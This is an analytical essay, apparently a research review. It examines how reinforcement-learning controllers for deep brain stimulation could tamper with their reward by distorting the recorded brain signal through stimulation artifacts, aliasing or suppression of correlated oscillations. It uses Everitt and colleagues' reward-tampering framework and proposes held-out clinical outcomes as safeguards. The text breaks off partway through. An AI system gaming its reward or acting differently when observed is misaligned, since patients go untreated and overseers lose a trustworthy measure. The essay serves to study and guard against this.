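# Held-out clinical outcomes as safeguards for AI systems that optimize brain signals

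## How brain stimulators use recorded signals, and what a learning controller is rewarded for

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses implanted electrodes to deliver electrical pulses to a structure deep in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders, especially Parkinson's disease, where it can relieve tremor, stiffness and slowness when medication is no longer enough. A conventional stimulator continuously repeats the same pulses until a clinician changes the settings. Newer devices also record the brain's electrical activity and adjust the pulses in response, which is called closed-loop or adaptive DBS. In the devices on the market, the rule for adjusting the pulses does not change by itself. Researchers are now building controllers that learn by trying different currents and increasingly choosing those that produce the most reward, a number computed from the recorded signal.

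That signal is a stand-in for the patient's condition, so a learning controller may improve the signal without helping the patient. Clinical trials face a related problem when a laboratory measurement substitutes for how patients feel, function or survive. Trial methodology suggests judging the controller by a held-out outcome, a clinical measure that is not part of the reward and that the controller cannot directly alter. Researchers can also compare several signals, assess the patient with the stimulation off, and require proof that a signal has a causal role in the treatment's effect before using it as a reward. How useful each safeguard is depends on how the device turns the recorded signal into the next pulse.

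### One cycle of closed-loop stimulation

To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus. Both are parts of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures involved in movement. Each electrode has several metal contacts, which can record as well as stimulate. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used a research implant in which one contact delivers the pulses and the two beside it record the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of nearby neurons.

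The later steps vary by device. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes them for the Medtronic Percept stimulator, as clinicians programmed it for the ADAPT-PD trial of adaptive stimulation. The device samples the voltage 250 times a second, separates the trace into its component frequencies and computes the power in a 5 Hz band, which the clinician has already chosen around the patient's largest peak between 8 and 30 Hz. The peak is usually in the beta range, above about 13 Hz, where many people with Parkinson's disease have unusually strong oscillations. The device compares the power in the band with one or two thresholds, and an algorithm uses the result to raise, lower or hold the amplitude of the pulses. The new current changes the neurons' activity, the electrode records the change,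 and the cycle repeats.

Single-threshold control works within fractions of a second. If the power stays above the threshold for longer than a set delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds, the amplitude ramps up to an upper limit in about 250 milliseconds; if the power stays below, the amplitude ramps down to a lower limit. This is meant to shorten long bursts of beta activity, which earlier studies had linked to worse symptoms. Dual-threshold control is meant to follow the much slower rise and fall of medication. The amplitude ramps up over a default of two and a half minutes when the power exceeds the upper threshold, and ramps down over five minutes when the power drops below the lower one. The amplitude stays constant while the power is between the thresholds.

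Clinicians set these numbers by examining the patient. With the patient off medication, they find the highest amplitude that controls symptoms with few side effects, which becomes the upper limit. With the patient on medication, they find the lowest amplitude that still controls symptoms, which becomes the lower limit. For dual-threshold control, the clinician then holds the stimulator at each limit and averages the signal power over 30 seconds. The power at the lower amplitude becomes the upper threshold, and the power at the higher amplitude becomes the lower threshold. Clinicians then do a standard movement examination and adjust the settings for up to two months. Some earlier studies had let the amplitude fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms occasionally returned, so the trial's clinicians set each patient's lower limit at a level that still gave acceptable relief.

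The adaptive feature was still investigational when Stanslaski and colleagues wrote. By December 2025, *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) listed the Percept as an adaptive stimulator in clinical use, with authorizations from the US Food and Drug Administration and in Europe. Its two modes follow fixed rules. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Gupta, Carter and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing adaptive devices rely on thresholds or on classifiers fitted in advance, and that no commercial one yet uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns from reward.

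### Notation for the loop

Five symbols are enough to describe the loop:

- *x* is the state of the brain, most of which no electrode records.
- *u* is the stimulation: its amplitude, its frequency, or both.
- *m* is the measurement, for instance beta power.
- *r* is the reward.
- *y* is the clinical outcome, such as how well the patient walks, speaks or sleeps.

The measurement, *m* = *h*(*x*, *u*), depends on both the brain's state *x* and the stimulation *u*. A typical reward is *r* = −*m* − *c*·*E*(*u*), where *E* is the energy used and *c* sets how heavily energy counts. The reward increases when the unwanted signal or the current decreases.

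Stimulation affects *m* in two ways. It treats the patient by changing brain activity, which in turn changes the recording. The current also directly reaches the recording contacts, which are millimetres away, and can alter the recording without any change in the neurons. Engineers call this a stimulation artifact. In single-threshold mode, the Percept has a default blanking period of 550 milliseconds after each change in stimulation, so that the change itself does not trigger a false detection.

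A toy example shows why the two routes matter to a controller that learns. Suppose the disease-related oscillation has strength *x* = *x*₀ − *ku*, where *u* is the current and *k* is the reduction per unit of current. The recording is *m* = *x* + *bu*, where *b* is the direct effect of each unit of current on the trace. With an energy penalty of *cu*, the reward is −*m* − *cu* = −*x*₀ + (*k* − *b* − *c*)*u*, so raising the current increases the reward whenever *k* − *b* exceeds *c*. A large *k* means that stimulation works, while a strongly negative *b* could mean that the current overloads the amplifier and flattens the recording. Both can increase the reward by the same amount, so the reward doesn't favor stimulation that works over stimulation that corrupts the recording.

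The reward *r* does not include the clinical outcome *y*. Even when the recording has no artifact, *y* depends on far more of *x* than the one oscillation that *m* tracks. For example, too much stimulation can impair speech or cause involuntary movements even while beta power looks excellent. With threshold control, *y* enters the loop only through the clinician, who watches the patient while setting the limits during visits. If a learning controller makes those visits unnecessary, *y* no longer enters the loop through the clinician.

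### Learning controllers in simulated brains

Three groups recently trained and tested learning controllers entirely in computer models of the basal ganglia. The models represent each region with ten neurons, use equations to describe the currents across each neuron's membrane, and can switch between a healthy and a Parkinsonian state. Stimulation adds a current to the neurons of the subthalamic nucleus. The controller measures some feature of the simulated activity, chooses a stimulation setting, receives a reward, and adjusts its rule for choosing settings.

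In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), the controller chooses every 2 milliseconds whether to deliver a pulse. Its reward depends only on average beta power, measured on the model's own scale. Below a threshold of 0.35, the reward is the square of ten times the distance from the threshold. Above the threshold, it is the negative of that square. A beta power of 0.25 therefore earns 1 and a beta power of 0.15 earns 4, so the incentive to lower beta power grows as it falls further below the threshold. The paper describes this reward as promoting energy efficiency, but the formula has no term for energy, so *c* is zero in the notation above.

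The paper compared the new controller with an older learning algorithm, not with ordinary fixed stimulation. In the longest of four test settings, the new controller brought the beta measure to 302, compared with 328 for the older one, and earned more reward. The paper interprets the higher reward as "higher behavioral performance", although the model does not simulate behaviour. Each training episode covers 60 milliseconds of brain activity, less than one cycle of a 13 Hz oscillation (about 77 milliseconds).

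Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared their controller with fixed stimulation in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, but they ran no experiment in a living brain. "In vivo" refers to the signals they chose, which they argue a device could obtain from a patient, and to their hope that the controller would keep learning after implantation with "no additional tuning from a neurologist". Many earlier simulated controllers had minimized a count of failed relays in the thalamus, which nobody can measure in a patient.

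Every 100 milliseconds, their controller picks a frequency of up to 185 Hz and an amplitude. The reward gives a weight of 0.68 to suppressing a synaptic signal in the globus pallidus internus between 1 and 20 Hz, and 0.32 to saving power. Within the power term, frequency counts for 85% and amplitude for 15%, because repeated high-frequency stimulation can cause a weak voice, trouble with eye movements and nausea. The frequency penalty is the closest the reward comes to *y*, but it penalizes a setting that may cause side effects without observing the side effects themselves. The trained controller still averaged 135 Hz, slightly above the 130 Hz of the fixed setting, and saved power by using a smaller amplitude.

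Gupta and colleagues, an overlapping group, replaced the neural network with a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and tracks the reward from each. Its options were 31 combinations of frequency and amplitude. The algorithm tries every combination once for a second, drops the worst six, and explores the rest less and less until it settles on one. It starts again when a timer runs out or when beta power drifts. The reward is −0.7 times beta power, plus 0.1 for moments without current, minus 0.2 times the strength of the current, with each quantity first scaled between 0 and 1. In almost every run the algorithm settled on 155 Hz at a low amplitude, and on small microcontrollers this took less than two minutes.

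| Condition in the simulated brain | Synaptic signal, 1–20 Hz | Beta power | Stimulation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2,200 | 348,000 | none |
| Parkinsonian, no stimulation | 3,140 | 896,000 | none |
| Fixed stimulation, 130 Hz | 1,360 | 361,000 | 494 |
| Controller of Carter and colleagues | 1,260 | 336,000 | 341 |
| Bandit of Gupta and colleagues | not given | 189,951 | 216 |

On these figures both learning controllers beat fixed stimulation, the bandit by a wide margin, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues took the numbers for fixed stimulation and the earlier controller from the earlier paper without rerunning them. They also left out their own algorithm's initial exploration, during which a patient would receive bad settings as well as good ones. The fixed setting is one typical combination, whereas a clinician would tune it to the patient. Gupta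 and colleagues also found that, in this model, recordings shorter than 500 milliseconds estimate power too unreliably to distinguish good settings from bad. If so, the earlier controller, which used 100-millisecond steps, was learning partly from noise.

The healthy row matters more here because both rewards keep rising as the signal falls below its healthy level. Carter's controller drove the synaptic signal 43% below that level, and the bandit drove beta power 45% below. Carter's controller also lowered beta power, which its reward did not include. Gupta and colleagues treat beta power at or below normal as a sign that the symptoms are under control. That may be too hasty, since beta oscillations also take part in ordinary voluntary movement (Oliveira, Coelho and colleagues, 2023, *Machine learning for adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease*). A simulation without a patient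 cannot show whether half the normal beta power is harmless.

The wording of the bandit paper obscures this gap. Gupta and colleagues introduce their results as a comparison of energy consumption "in addition to patient outcome", but the table reports only beta power and power usage. They say in the same passage that they measure patient outcomes by beta power, so a close reader won't be misled. But they are using the name of *y* for *m*, and a reader who saw only the summary sentence would think that someone had checked on a patient. The paper does include one way a patient's experience could reach the controller. In a simulated run, the user reports discomfort at round 75, the algorithm rules out the current setting, and by round 111 it has settled on the second best. This veto catches only harms that a patient notices and attributes to the device.

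These simulations also leave out the direct effect of the current on the recording. In the model that both groups used, the pulses act on the subthalamic nucleus, and the measurement comes from simulated neurons in the globus pallidus. This is equivalent to setting *b* to zero in the toy example. Good performance in these simulations is therefore no evidence of how a controller would behave when its current can distort the recording.

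### The test in four patients

At least one learning controller has run in people. Gao and colleagues tested theirs in four patients with Parkinson's disease during monthly visits to Duke University Medical Center. Between visits, they trained it on stored recordings from the same four patients, beginning with sessions in which the stimulation amplitude had varied at random above a safe minimum. Every 2 seconds, the controller used the last 20 seconds of beta amplitude to set the stimulation between zero and the level the patient's clinicians had prescribed, which it could not exceed.

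At each step, the reward falls by 1 point if beta amplitude is at or above a threshold, and by up to 0.3 points for stimulation current. Considering a single step alone, full stimulation gives a higher expected reward than none only if it lowers the chance of reaching the threshold by more than 30 percentage points. Unlike the rewards in the simulations, this one does not increase as beta activity falls further below the threshold.

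Gao and colleagues also measured *y*. Near the end of each session, which lasted 5 to 20 minutes, the patient opened and closed a hand as fast as possible for 10 seconds in front of a motion sensor, then rated the treatment from 1 to 10. A watch recorded what share of the session the patient had spent with at least mild tremor. The researchers used none of these measures in the training reward, because they arrive once a session and the algorithm needs a number every 2 seconds. But they did use them in a separate model that estimates from past data how well a new controller would do, so that they could pick the most promising candidates for the next visit. The clinical measures were therefore not fully held out, since they could influence which controllers a patient received.

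The controllers used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation, a statistically significant saving in all four patients. Most comparisons with continuous stimulation on beta amplitude, hand speed, tremor and ratings showed no significant difference, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the treatment was equally effective. The data do not quite support that conclusion, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference. To show that a treatment is no worse, researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept and then rule out a loss that large. The two versions of the controller ran for about 15 hours in total across the four patients, always in the clinic. This shows that a learning controller can run in a person without obvious failure, but it is too little time to reveal a slow divergence between *m* and *y*. Gupta and colleagues mention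 no other patient experiment with reinforcement learning in their 2026 survey of related work.

### Rewards from people without implants

Other learning systems take part of their reward from the brain activity of a person watching. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records through the scalp, picks up error-related potentials, brief responses that occur when a person perceives a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses them as a proxy for reward because they are involuntary, so the person can give feedback without interrupting the task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm reaching past obstacles learned faster with these signals in its reward, and at some weightings succeeded more often than an arm trained on a sparse reward without them. Functional near-infrared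 spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track changes in blood flow near the brain's surface. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) showed that fNIRS recordings of passive viewers carry information about how well an agent is performing. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used fNIRS signals to supplement a simulated robot's usual learning signal, which improved its training. Here *m* is the viewer's brain response and *y* is whether the robot did its job. The robot doesn't stimulate the brain and can change *m* only through what the viewer sees. Researchers can also easily read *y* from the simulation, whereas with a brain stimulator they have to examine the patient.

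## When changing a brain signal is treatment and when it is reward tampering

A fall in beta power during stimulation may mean that the treatment is working, or only that the current has distorted the recording. The controller is designed to change the signal, so a change alone is not evidence of either a fault or a benefit.

Reward tampering is easier to recognize in other machines than in a brain stimulator. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving, although it has plainly not arrived. In a stimulator, the same current can both treat the patient and distort the recording, so researchers need to know how it changed the signal.

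### The definition

Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" to describe a learning system inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward, which weakens or breaks the link between the reward and the intended task. The system can alter the reward function, the program that turns an observation into a number, or it can alter the input to that program. A stimulator's controller normally cannot rewrite the formula for *r*, but its current reaches the contacts that supply *m*, so tampering with the input is the main concern here.

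A reward function depends on an assumed relation between what the system observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relation is acceptable, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. The system tampers with its input when it pushes the relation outside the range the designers intended. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

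A footnote defines the relation, "somewhat loosely", by how intervening on a relevant feature would affect the input. Intervening means setting a variable instead of observing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. A farmer can learn something about the season by seeing the sprinkler on, but not by switching it on by hand. Likewise, a fall in beta power may be a sign that the patient is doing well if it happens by itself, but may not be if a current forced it.

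For a stimulator, we can imagine holding the severity of the disease fixed and reading *m* at different currents. If *m* is 10 at every permitted current, the relation between *m* and severity is intact, and a lower reading means a milder disease. If *m* is 10 at one current and 4 at another, the current has changed the relation. Whether that counts as tampering depends on the range of conditions in which the designers expect *m* to track the disease. That range can't be determined from the recordings, so the designers have to state which currents, frequencies, medication states and activities it includes.

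### The paths from current to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse such systems with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system can gain from influencing something only if that thing lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, from the system's action to its reward. Their diagram has one path on which the action changes the state of the world, and another on which the action changes how the state appears. A stimulator has more:

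- *u* → disease-related activity → *m* → *r*. This is treatment. Another arrow runs from the disease-related activity to the clinical outcome *y*, so the reward and the patient improve together.
- *u* → energy use → *r*. A lower current earns more reward, whatever happens in the brain.
- *u* → contacts and amplifier → *m* → *r*. The current corrupts the recording.
- *u* → muscles, movement or heartbeat → *m* → *r*. The current removes a contribution to the signal that never came from neurons.
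- *u* → accompanying oscillation → *m* → *r*. The current suppresses a correlate, an oscillation that occurs alongside the symptom without causing it, so no arrow runs from the oscillation to *y*.
- *u* → mood or judgement → rating → *r*. The current alters the person who reports the outcome. This path exists only if ratings enter the reward.

The last four are the ways the signal can improve without the patient improving. This kind of diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Carter, Gupta and their colleagues left the arrow from the current to the recording out of their simulations, but in a patient the current does affect the recording, and the strength of that effect has to be measured.

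Anaesthetists use the bispectral index, a number computed from scalp recordings, to estimate how deeply a patient is unconscious. The index reflects muscle activity as well as brain activity, so a muscle relaxant can lower it in someone who is awake.

Stimulation can also alter the patient whose reports feed into the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe 1954 experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep. The paper adds that doctors have seen similar effects in people with therapeutic electrodes. It classes these cases as tampering with the reward function because the electrode acts on the animal's own reward. A stimulator whose reward includes a patient's ratings could do something similar by lifting the patient's mood while the tremor stays the same. The discomfort button in Gupta's simulation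 would also be vulnerable, since a current that dulls discomfort removes the reason to press it.

### Whether suppressing a correlate is tampering

In the correlate case, the electrode records accurately and the reward function calculates correctly, so it is not obvious that any tampering has occurred. Suppose a disease of severity 10 produces stiffness of 10 and an oscillation of 10. Stimulation lowers the oscillation to 4, which the electrode correctly records, but leaves the stiffness at 10.

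If the relevant feature is the oscillation, the relation between feature and observation is intact, because an oscillation of 4 gives a reading of 4. The controller has merely found a rewarded state that nobody wanted. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming a badly specified reward. They don't draw the boundary quite consistently, since their introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering, while a later section describes input tampering as a kind of gaming. But this case fits their example of gaming without tampering well, because the system in that example visits wrongly rewarded states without changing the relation between feature and observation.

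If the relevant feature is instead the severity of the disease, the stimulation counts as reward tampering, because a severity of 10 used to give a reading of 10 and now gives a reading of 4.

The second choice is better because the definition refers to features that matter for the intended task, and the task is to treat the patient. An engineer who picks the oscillation as the relevant feature assumes that lowering it helps, which is still in doubt. Everitt and colleagues also discuss an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. The camera accurately shows the picture, but they regard this as tampering because the image no longer tracks what matters for the task. An electrode that accurately records a suppressed correlate of the illness is much like that camera.

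If the patient's condition is always the relevant feature, every poor proxy for it might seem to be a case of tampering, and the term would stop being useful. Asking what the stimulation changed helps separate tampering from a poor choice of signal. The controller has tampered with the signal if the oscillation rose and fell with the disease until the stimulation broke that connection. If the oscillation never tracked the disease in this patient, there was no connection to break, and the signal was poorly chosen. A better amplifier would fix neither problem. Researchers would need evidence that the signal lies on the causal path to the symptom, which formal tests of mediation try to provide.

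### Side effects, tolerance and badly chosen rewards

A patient can also do badly for reasons unrelated to tampering. Suppose a current relieves stiffness, lowers beta power and slurs the patient's speech. The slurred speech is a side effect rather than a sign of tampering, because beta power still tracks stiffness as it was supposed to. However, a reward that does not include speech will not discourage this harm.

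Tolerance means the same current gradually has less effect. If beta power rises again as symptoms return, the reward falls and correctly reflects the problem. If symptoms return while beta power stays low, beta power no longer tracks symptoms as it did. This change alone is a measurement fault, which might come from scar tissue around the electrode or from the progress of the disease. It becomes reward tampering when the controller's choice of current causes the mismatch and the controller gains reward from it.

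A badly chosen reward can fail even when the recording is accurate. If the reward penalizes energy use too heavily, the controller will under-treat the patient to save current. The rewards in the simulations by Carter, Gupta and their colleagues have this kind of fault, since they kept rising as the signal fell below its healthy level. A designer can fix such a reward by changing its formula, but this does not fix a corrupted recording, because the new formula still receives the wrong input.

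### How the current corrupts the recording

Petkos, Guiho and colleagues (2019), in *A high-performance 4 nV (√Hz)^−1 analog front-end architecture for artefact suppression*, report that typical therapeutic pulses are 2 to 3.5 volts, while the local field potential at these electrodes is 1 to 10 millionths of a volt, up to six orders of magnitude smaller. Because the two recording contacts pick up nearly the same pulse, the device subtracts one recording from the other before amplifying what remains.

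The subtraction works less well when the two contacts differ in impedance (roughly, electrical resistance). The mismatch lets part of the pulse leak into the amplifier, which then has less capacity left for the brain signal. In *Mitigating Mismatch Compression in Differential Local Field Potentials*, Tiruvadi, James and colleagues (2023) followed six patients who had received DBS for depression that other treatments had not relieved. Over 28 weeks, the difference in impedance between the two contacts ranged from 0 to 600 ohms, and it changed greatly from week to week during the first ten weeks.

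Their computer model represents the overloaded amplifier with the function tanh, which is almost a straight line for small inputs and flattens out for large ones. The amplifier multiplies a small oscillation on top of a leaked pulse of size *A* by the slope at that point, 1 − tanh²(*A*). This factor is 1 with no leak, 0.79 at *A* = 0.5 (the leak that the model assumes), and 0.42 at *A* = 1. In the simulation, a 15 Hz oscillation of constant strength seemed to shrink as the stimulation voltage rose, which corresponds to the negative *b* in the earlier toy example.

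The artifact can also raise measured power. When Tiruvadi and colleagues placed a lead at the boundary between salt water and a gel, neither of which contains neurons, the mismatch grew and measured power rose in every frequency band. An overloaded amplifier adds spurious frequencies as well as shrinking real ones. A controller that minimizes measured power would avoid settings where the artifact raises the reading, but it would favor settings where the artifact lowers it.

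The device in that study, Medtronic's first-generation Activa PC+S, adds a 105.5 Hz marker tone of constant strength to every recording. Any change in the tone's measured strength therefore reveals the fault in the amplifier. The measured strength dropped sharply, across patients and on both sides of the brain, when continuous therapy began in the fourth week. Adding the tone is close to the intervention imagined in the definition, because engineers can compare a known input with the recorded output.

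The stimulation frequency also affects where the artifact appears in the recording. A recorder that takes 250 samples a second records frequencies above 125 Hz as lower ones. *Effects of anterior thalamic nuclei stimulation on hippocampal activity* describes a patient with epilepsy in whom stimulation at 145 Hz appeared in the brain recording as a 105 Hz artifact. When the researchers changed the stimulation to 80 Hz, the artifact moved to 80 Hz.

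Folding could reward a controller that chooses its own stimulation frequency. Pulses at 135 Hz also contain energy at 270 Hz, twice that frequency, which an unfiltered recorder of this kind would display at 20 Hz, inside the beta band. Pulses at 155 Hz also contain energy at 310 Hz, which would appear at 60 Hz, outside the band. Moving from 135 to 155 Hz would therefore lower the measured beta power even if brain activity did not change.

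Newer hardware reduces these risks. *Chronic Sensing of Subthalamic Local Field Potentials* (Cummins, Kochanski and colleagues, 2021) compared the Activa PC+S with its successor, the Percept, in one patient with the same electrodes and nearly the same stimulation. During stimulation, the older device showed peaks at 13.3 and 27.3 Hz. Both lie in the beta band, but their strength barely varied, unlike real beta activity, which comes in bursts. The researchers judged them to be artifacts. The Percept samples 100,000 times a second and filters the signal before reducing the rate to 250. Its recordings had no such peaks and showed beta power falling as the current rose, while the patient's stiffness and slowness eased.

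Even with better hardware, artifact can remain in the recording at some stimulation settings. In tests at different currents, *Artifact characterization and mitigation techniques during concurrent sensing and stimulation* found that the main artifact occupied about 147 to 153 Hz at 2 milliamps and about 140 to 180 Hz at 5.3 milliamps. A filter tuned at a low current may therefore let part of the artifact through at a high one. A learning controller tries many currents, including some at which nobody has checked the recording.

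### Heartbeats, walking and involuntary movement

The patient's heartbeat and movement also contaminate the signal. Cummins and colleagues cite a report that found heartbeat artifacts in 65.2% of Percept devices implanted below the left collarbone. In their review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) warn that these artifacts can reach the beta band and wrongly trigger or suppress adaptive stimulation. The safeguards built into current devices are amplitude limits, smoothing and short waiting periods, which the reviewers consider insufficient against movement.

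*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem arising while the commercial dual-threshold mode was being programmed for eight patients. Four had periods of dyskinesia, involuntary movement that medication or stimulation can bring on, even though the stimulation was following beta power as planned. Dyskinesia can produce movement artifacts that the device registers as high beta power. The device then raises the current, which can make the dyskinesia worse and produce more artifacts. The paper calls this "artifact-related maladaptation". In one patient, a recording in the clinic confirmed that the rise in power during walking came mainly from artifacts. The clinicians switched to the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper limit on the current, and made the device wait for 3.6 seconds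 of high power before responding.

This was false sensing, not tampering. The device followed a fixed rule, and the artifact raised the reading, so a controller rewarded for low beta power would have lost reward. It might even have learned to turn the current down during dyskinesia, which would have helped. But walking also raised the reading, so the same reward would favour any current that made the patient walk less. The reading would be equally low whether the patient was resting comfortably or was too stiff to get up.

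### Oscillations at half the stimulation frequency

Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a signal comes from the brain at all. When stimulation runs at 130 Hz, recordings from many patients contain a narrow peak at 65 Hz, half the stimulation frequency. The peak lies in the gamma band, roughly 40 to 100 Hz, which researchers associate with movement. Because its frequency follows the stimulator, they have often dismissed it as an artifact. The peak may instead reflect entrainment, in which a natural rhythm of the neurons locks to every second pulse.

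Sermon, Benjaber and colleagues (2024), in *1:2 entrainment is not a device-induced artefact, except when it is*, suggest changing the patient's state while keeping stimulation constant. If the peak comes and goes with medication or sleep, its source must be the brain, and they report that it appears only on medication. In a patient stimulated in the globus pallidus, the peak appeared in the cortex but not near the stimulating electrode, where an artifact should be strongest. The peak also disappears at higher currents, as *Sub-harmonic entrainment of cortical gamma oscillations to deep brain stimulation* found in all three of its patients at 150 Hz.

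The device needs checking too. In tanks of salt water, the Percept and two research stimulators produced no peak at half the stimulation frequency, but earlier work had traced such a peak to electrical noise in a stimulator made by PINS, a Chinese company. Sampling can also create one. At 3,185 samples a second, the 24th multiple of 130 Hz (3,120 Hz) shows up as a signal at exactly 65 Hz. In simulations by Sermon and colleagues, the false peak appeared at that rate but not at 3,100 samples a second.

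*Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker* (Mathiopoulou, Habets and colleagues, 2025) found the peak in 15 of 19 patients on medication. Eight of the 15 had a gamma rhythm without stimulation, at about 78 Hz on average. As the current rose, this rhythm gradually slowed until it locked to half the stimulation frequency, which is hard to explain as an electrical fault. In the nine patients who did a finger-tapping task, the peak grew stronger during movement, and these patients raised their fingers faster than four patients without the peak. The difference in speed is weak evidence because the comparison group had only four people. The overall motor benefit of stimulation did not differ significantly between patients with and without the peak.

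On this evidence the peak is usually neural, though each device needs its own test. Being neural does not make the peak safe as a reward. Koeglsperger and colleagues list it as a strong emerging candidate for controlling adaptive stimulation, yet seven of the 15 patients had no gamma peak until stimulation produced one. Researchers still disagree about how this happens. In *Pre-existing oscillatory activity as a condition for sub-harmonic entrainment*, Sermon, Starr and colleagues (2024) describe stimulation capturing an existing rhythm in the cortex, while the critics they answer model stimulation creating a new rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus. In either case, a controller rewarded for gamma power could learn to stimulate in ways that increase it. The recording would be free of artifact, but the patient would benefit only if the gamma activity helps movement instead of merely accompanying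 it.

### Tampering without intention

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, a bandit algorithm can have an incentive to tamper with its reward, even though it has no model of amplifiers and does little more than compare a few dozen averages. The definition doesn't refer to beliefs or plans. A system has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether exploiting such an opportunity takes advanced causal reasoning, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

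An algorithm can tamper with its reward just by selecting among settings, without any model of why a reading is low. Gupta's algorithm tries 31 settings and drops those with the lowest reward. Suppose that at one setting the true beta power is 8 but the amplifier compresses it to a reading of 5, while at the best setting with an accurate reading, both the true power and the reading are 6. If the two settings use the same energy, the algorithm will end up favoring the first because its reading is lower.

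Reward tampering in a stimulator therefore requires both a way for the current to change the reading without acting through the disease and a process that keeps whichever settings produce the highest reward. A threshold device meets only the first condition. A false reading can make it deliver the wrong current, as in Busch's patients, but it does not learn to favor currents that produce false readings. None of the devices in these artifact studies learned from reward, so the studies show that current can distort the reading in this way, but not that a controller has exploited the distortion in a patient. A clinician who tries the settings and keeps the one with the lowest beta power is selecting by hand, and can also end up with a setting that only appears best because of a false reading.

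In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that learning agents were mostly not capable of serious tampering. In many of their examples, the agent has to discover an exploit, such as a flaw in a game's code. A stimulator's controller may not need that ability, because the settings its designers let it choose from may include one that corrupts the recording.

A controller that steers by the same recording that determines its reward, as Gao's did, has some incentive to keep the recording accurate because it needs the information. Everitt and colleagues expect a shared recording to reduce the incentive to tamper somewhat. The protection is weak for a stimulator, because a recording stuck at a low value produces a high reward without any further steering.

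They also analyse Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the system's overall estimate of the state of the world instead of its latest observation, so that earlier, uncorrupted observations still count. This remedy works only if some of the observations show progress on the task. A stimulator that records only beta power never observes how the patient walks or speaks, and no estimate built from its recordings can make up for that, so someone has to measure the patient by other means.

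## What makes an outcome measure independent of the controller

A second measure of the patient helps only if it cannot fail in the same way as the first. A second electrode beside the first would pick up the same artifact. A questionnaire would be little better if the stimulator could improve the patient's mood without easing the disease. Anaesthesia is a good field for working out what a held-out outcome needs, because doctors already use a number computed from brain signals to guide it, and researchers have tested that number on people who could show when it was wrong.

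### Five conditions

1. The outcome is absent from the reward. Any measure in the reward comes under the same pressure as beta power. If the reward included a tremor score, a current that disturbed the tremor sensor could earn as much as one that stopped the tremor. Choosing among trained controllers by their tremor scores, as Gao's team did, applies a weaker form of the same pressure.
2. The controller never observes the outcome, or anything that reveals when someone is measuring it. A controller with no reward for the outcome has no incentive to cheat on the test, but its rule may still respond to the test. If it delivers more current whenever the patient sits still in a clinic, the score describes a treatment that the patient does not get at home.
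3. Stimulation can change the outcome only by changing the patient's condition. In a causal diagram, every directed path from the current *u* to the recorded outcome *y* has to pass through that condition. Any other path lets the score improve while the patient stays ill.
4. A different instrument or person measures it. This protects against faults that the current does not cause, such as a damaged lead that distorts every number computed from the same recording. If a person does the measuring, that person should not know the settings, because the expectation of a benefit can raise the score.
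5. It matters to the patient. Shoe size meets the first four conditions and would be useless.

Whether a measure meets these conditions depends on what the controller can do. Hand movement is a reasonable test of wakefulness if the controller gives only a sedative, but a bad one if it can also give a drug that paralyses the hand.

### Awake, paralysed and able to answer

The bispectral index (BIS) runs from 0 (no detectable electrical activity in the brain) to 100 (normal wakefulness). Anaesthetists generally aim for a value below 60 during surgery. They also use muscle relaxants in 62% of general anaesthetics, according to *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026). The relaxants make it easier to insert a breathing tube and position the patient, but they also prevent a waking patient from moving to warn the staff.

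In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues tested BIS on ten volunteers who were awake but could not move. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a post on a specialist anaesthesia blog, describes the method. The volunteers, who all worked in anaesthesia, received succinylcholine and then rocuronium, which paralyse muscles without causing unconsciousness. An inflated blood-pressure cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm, so the volunteers could answer questions with hand signals.

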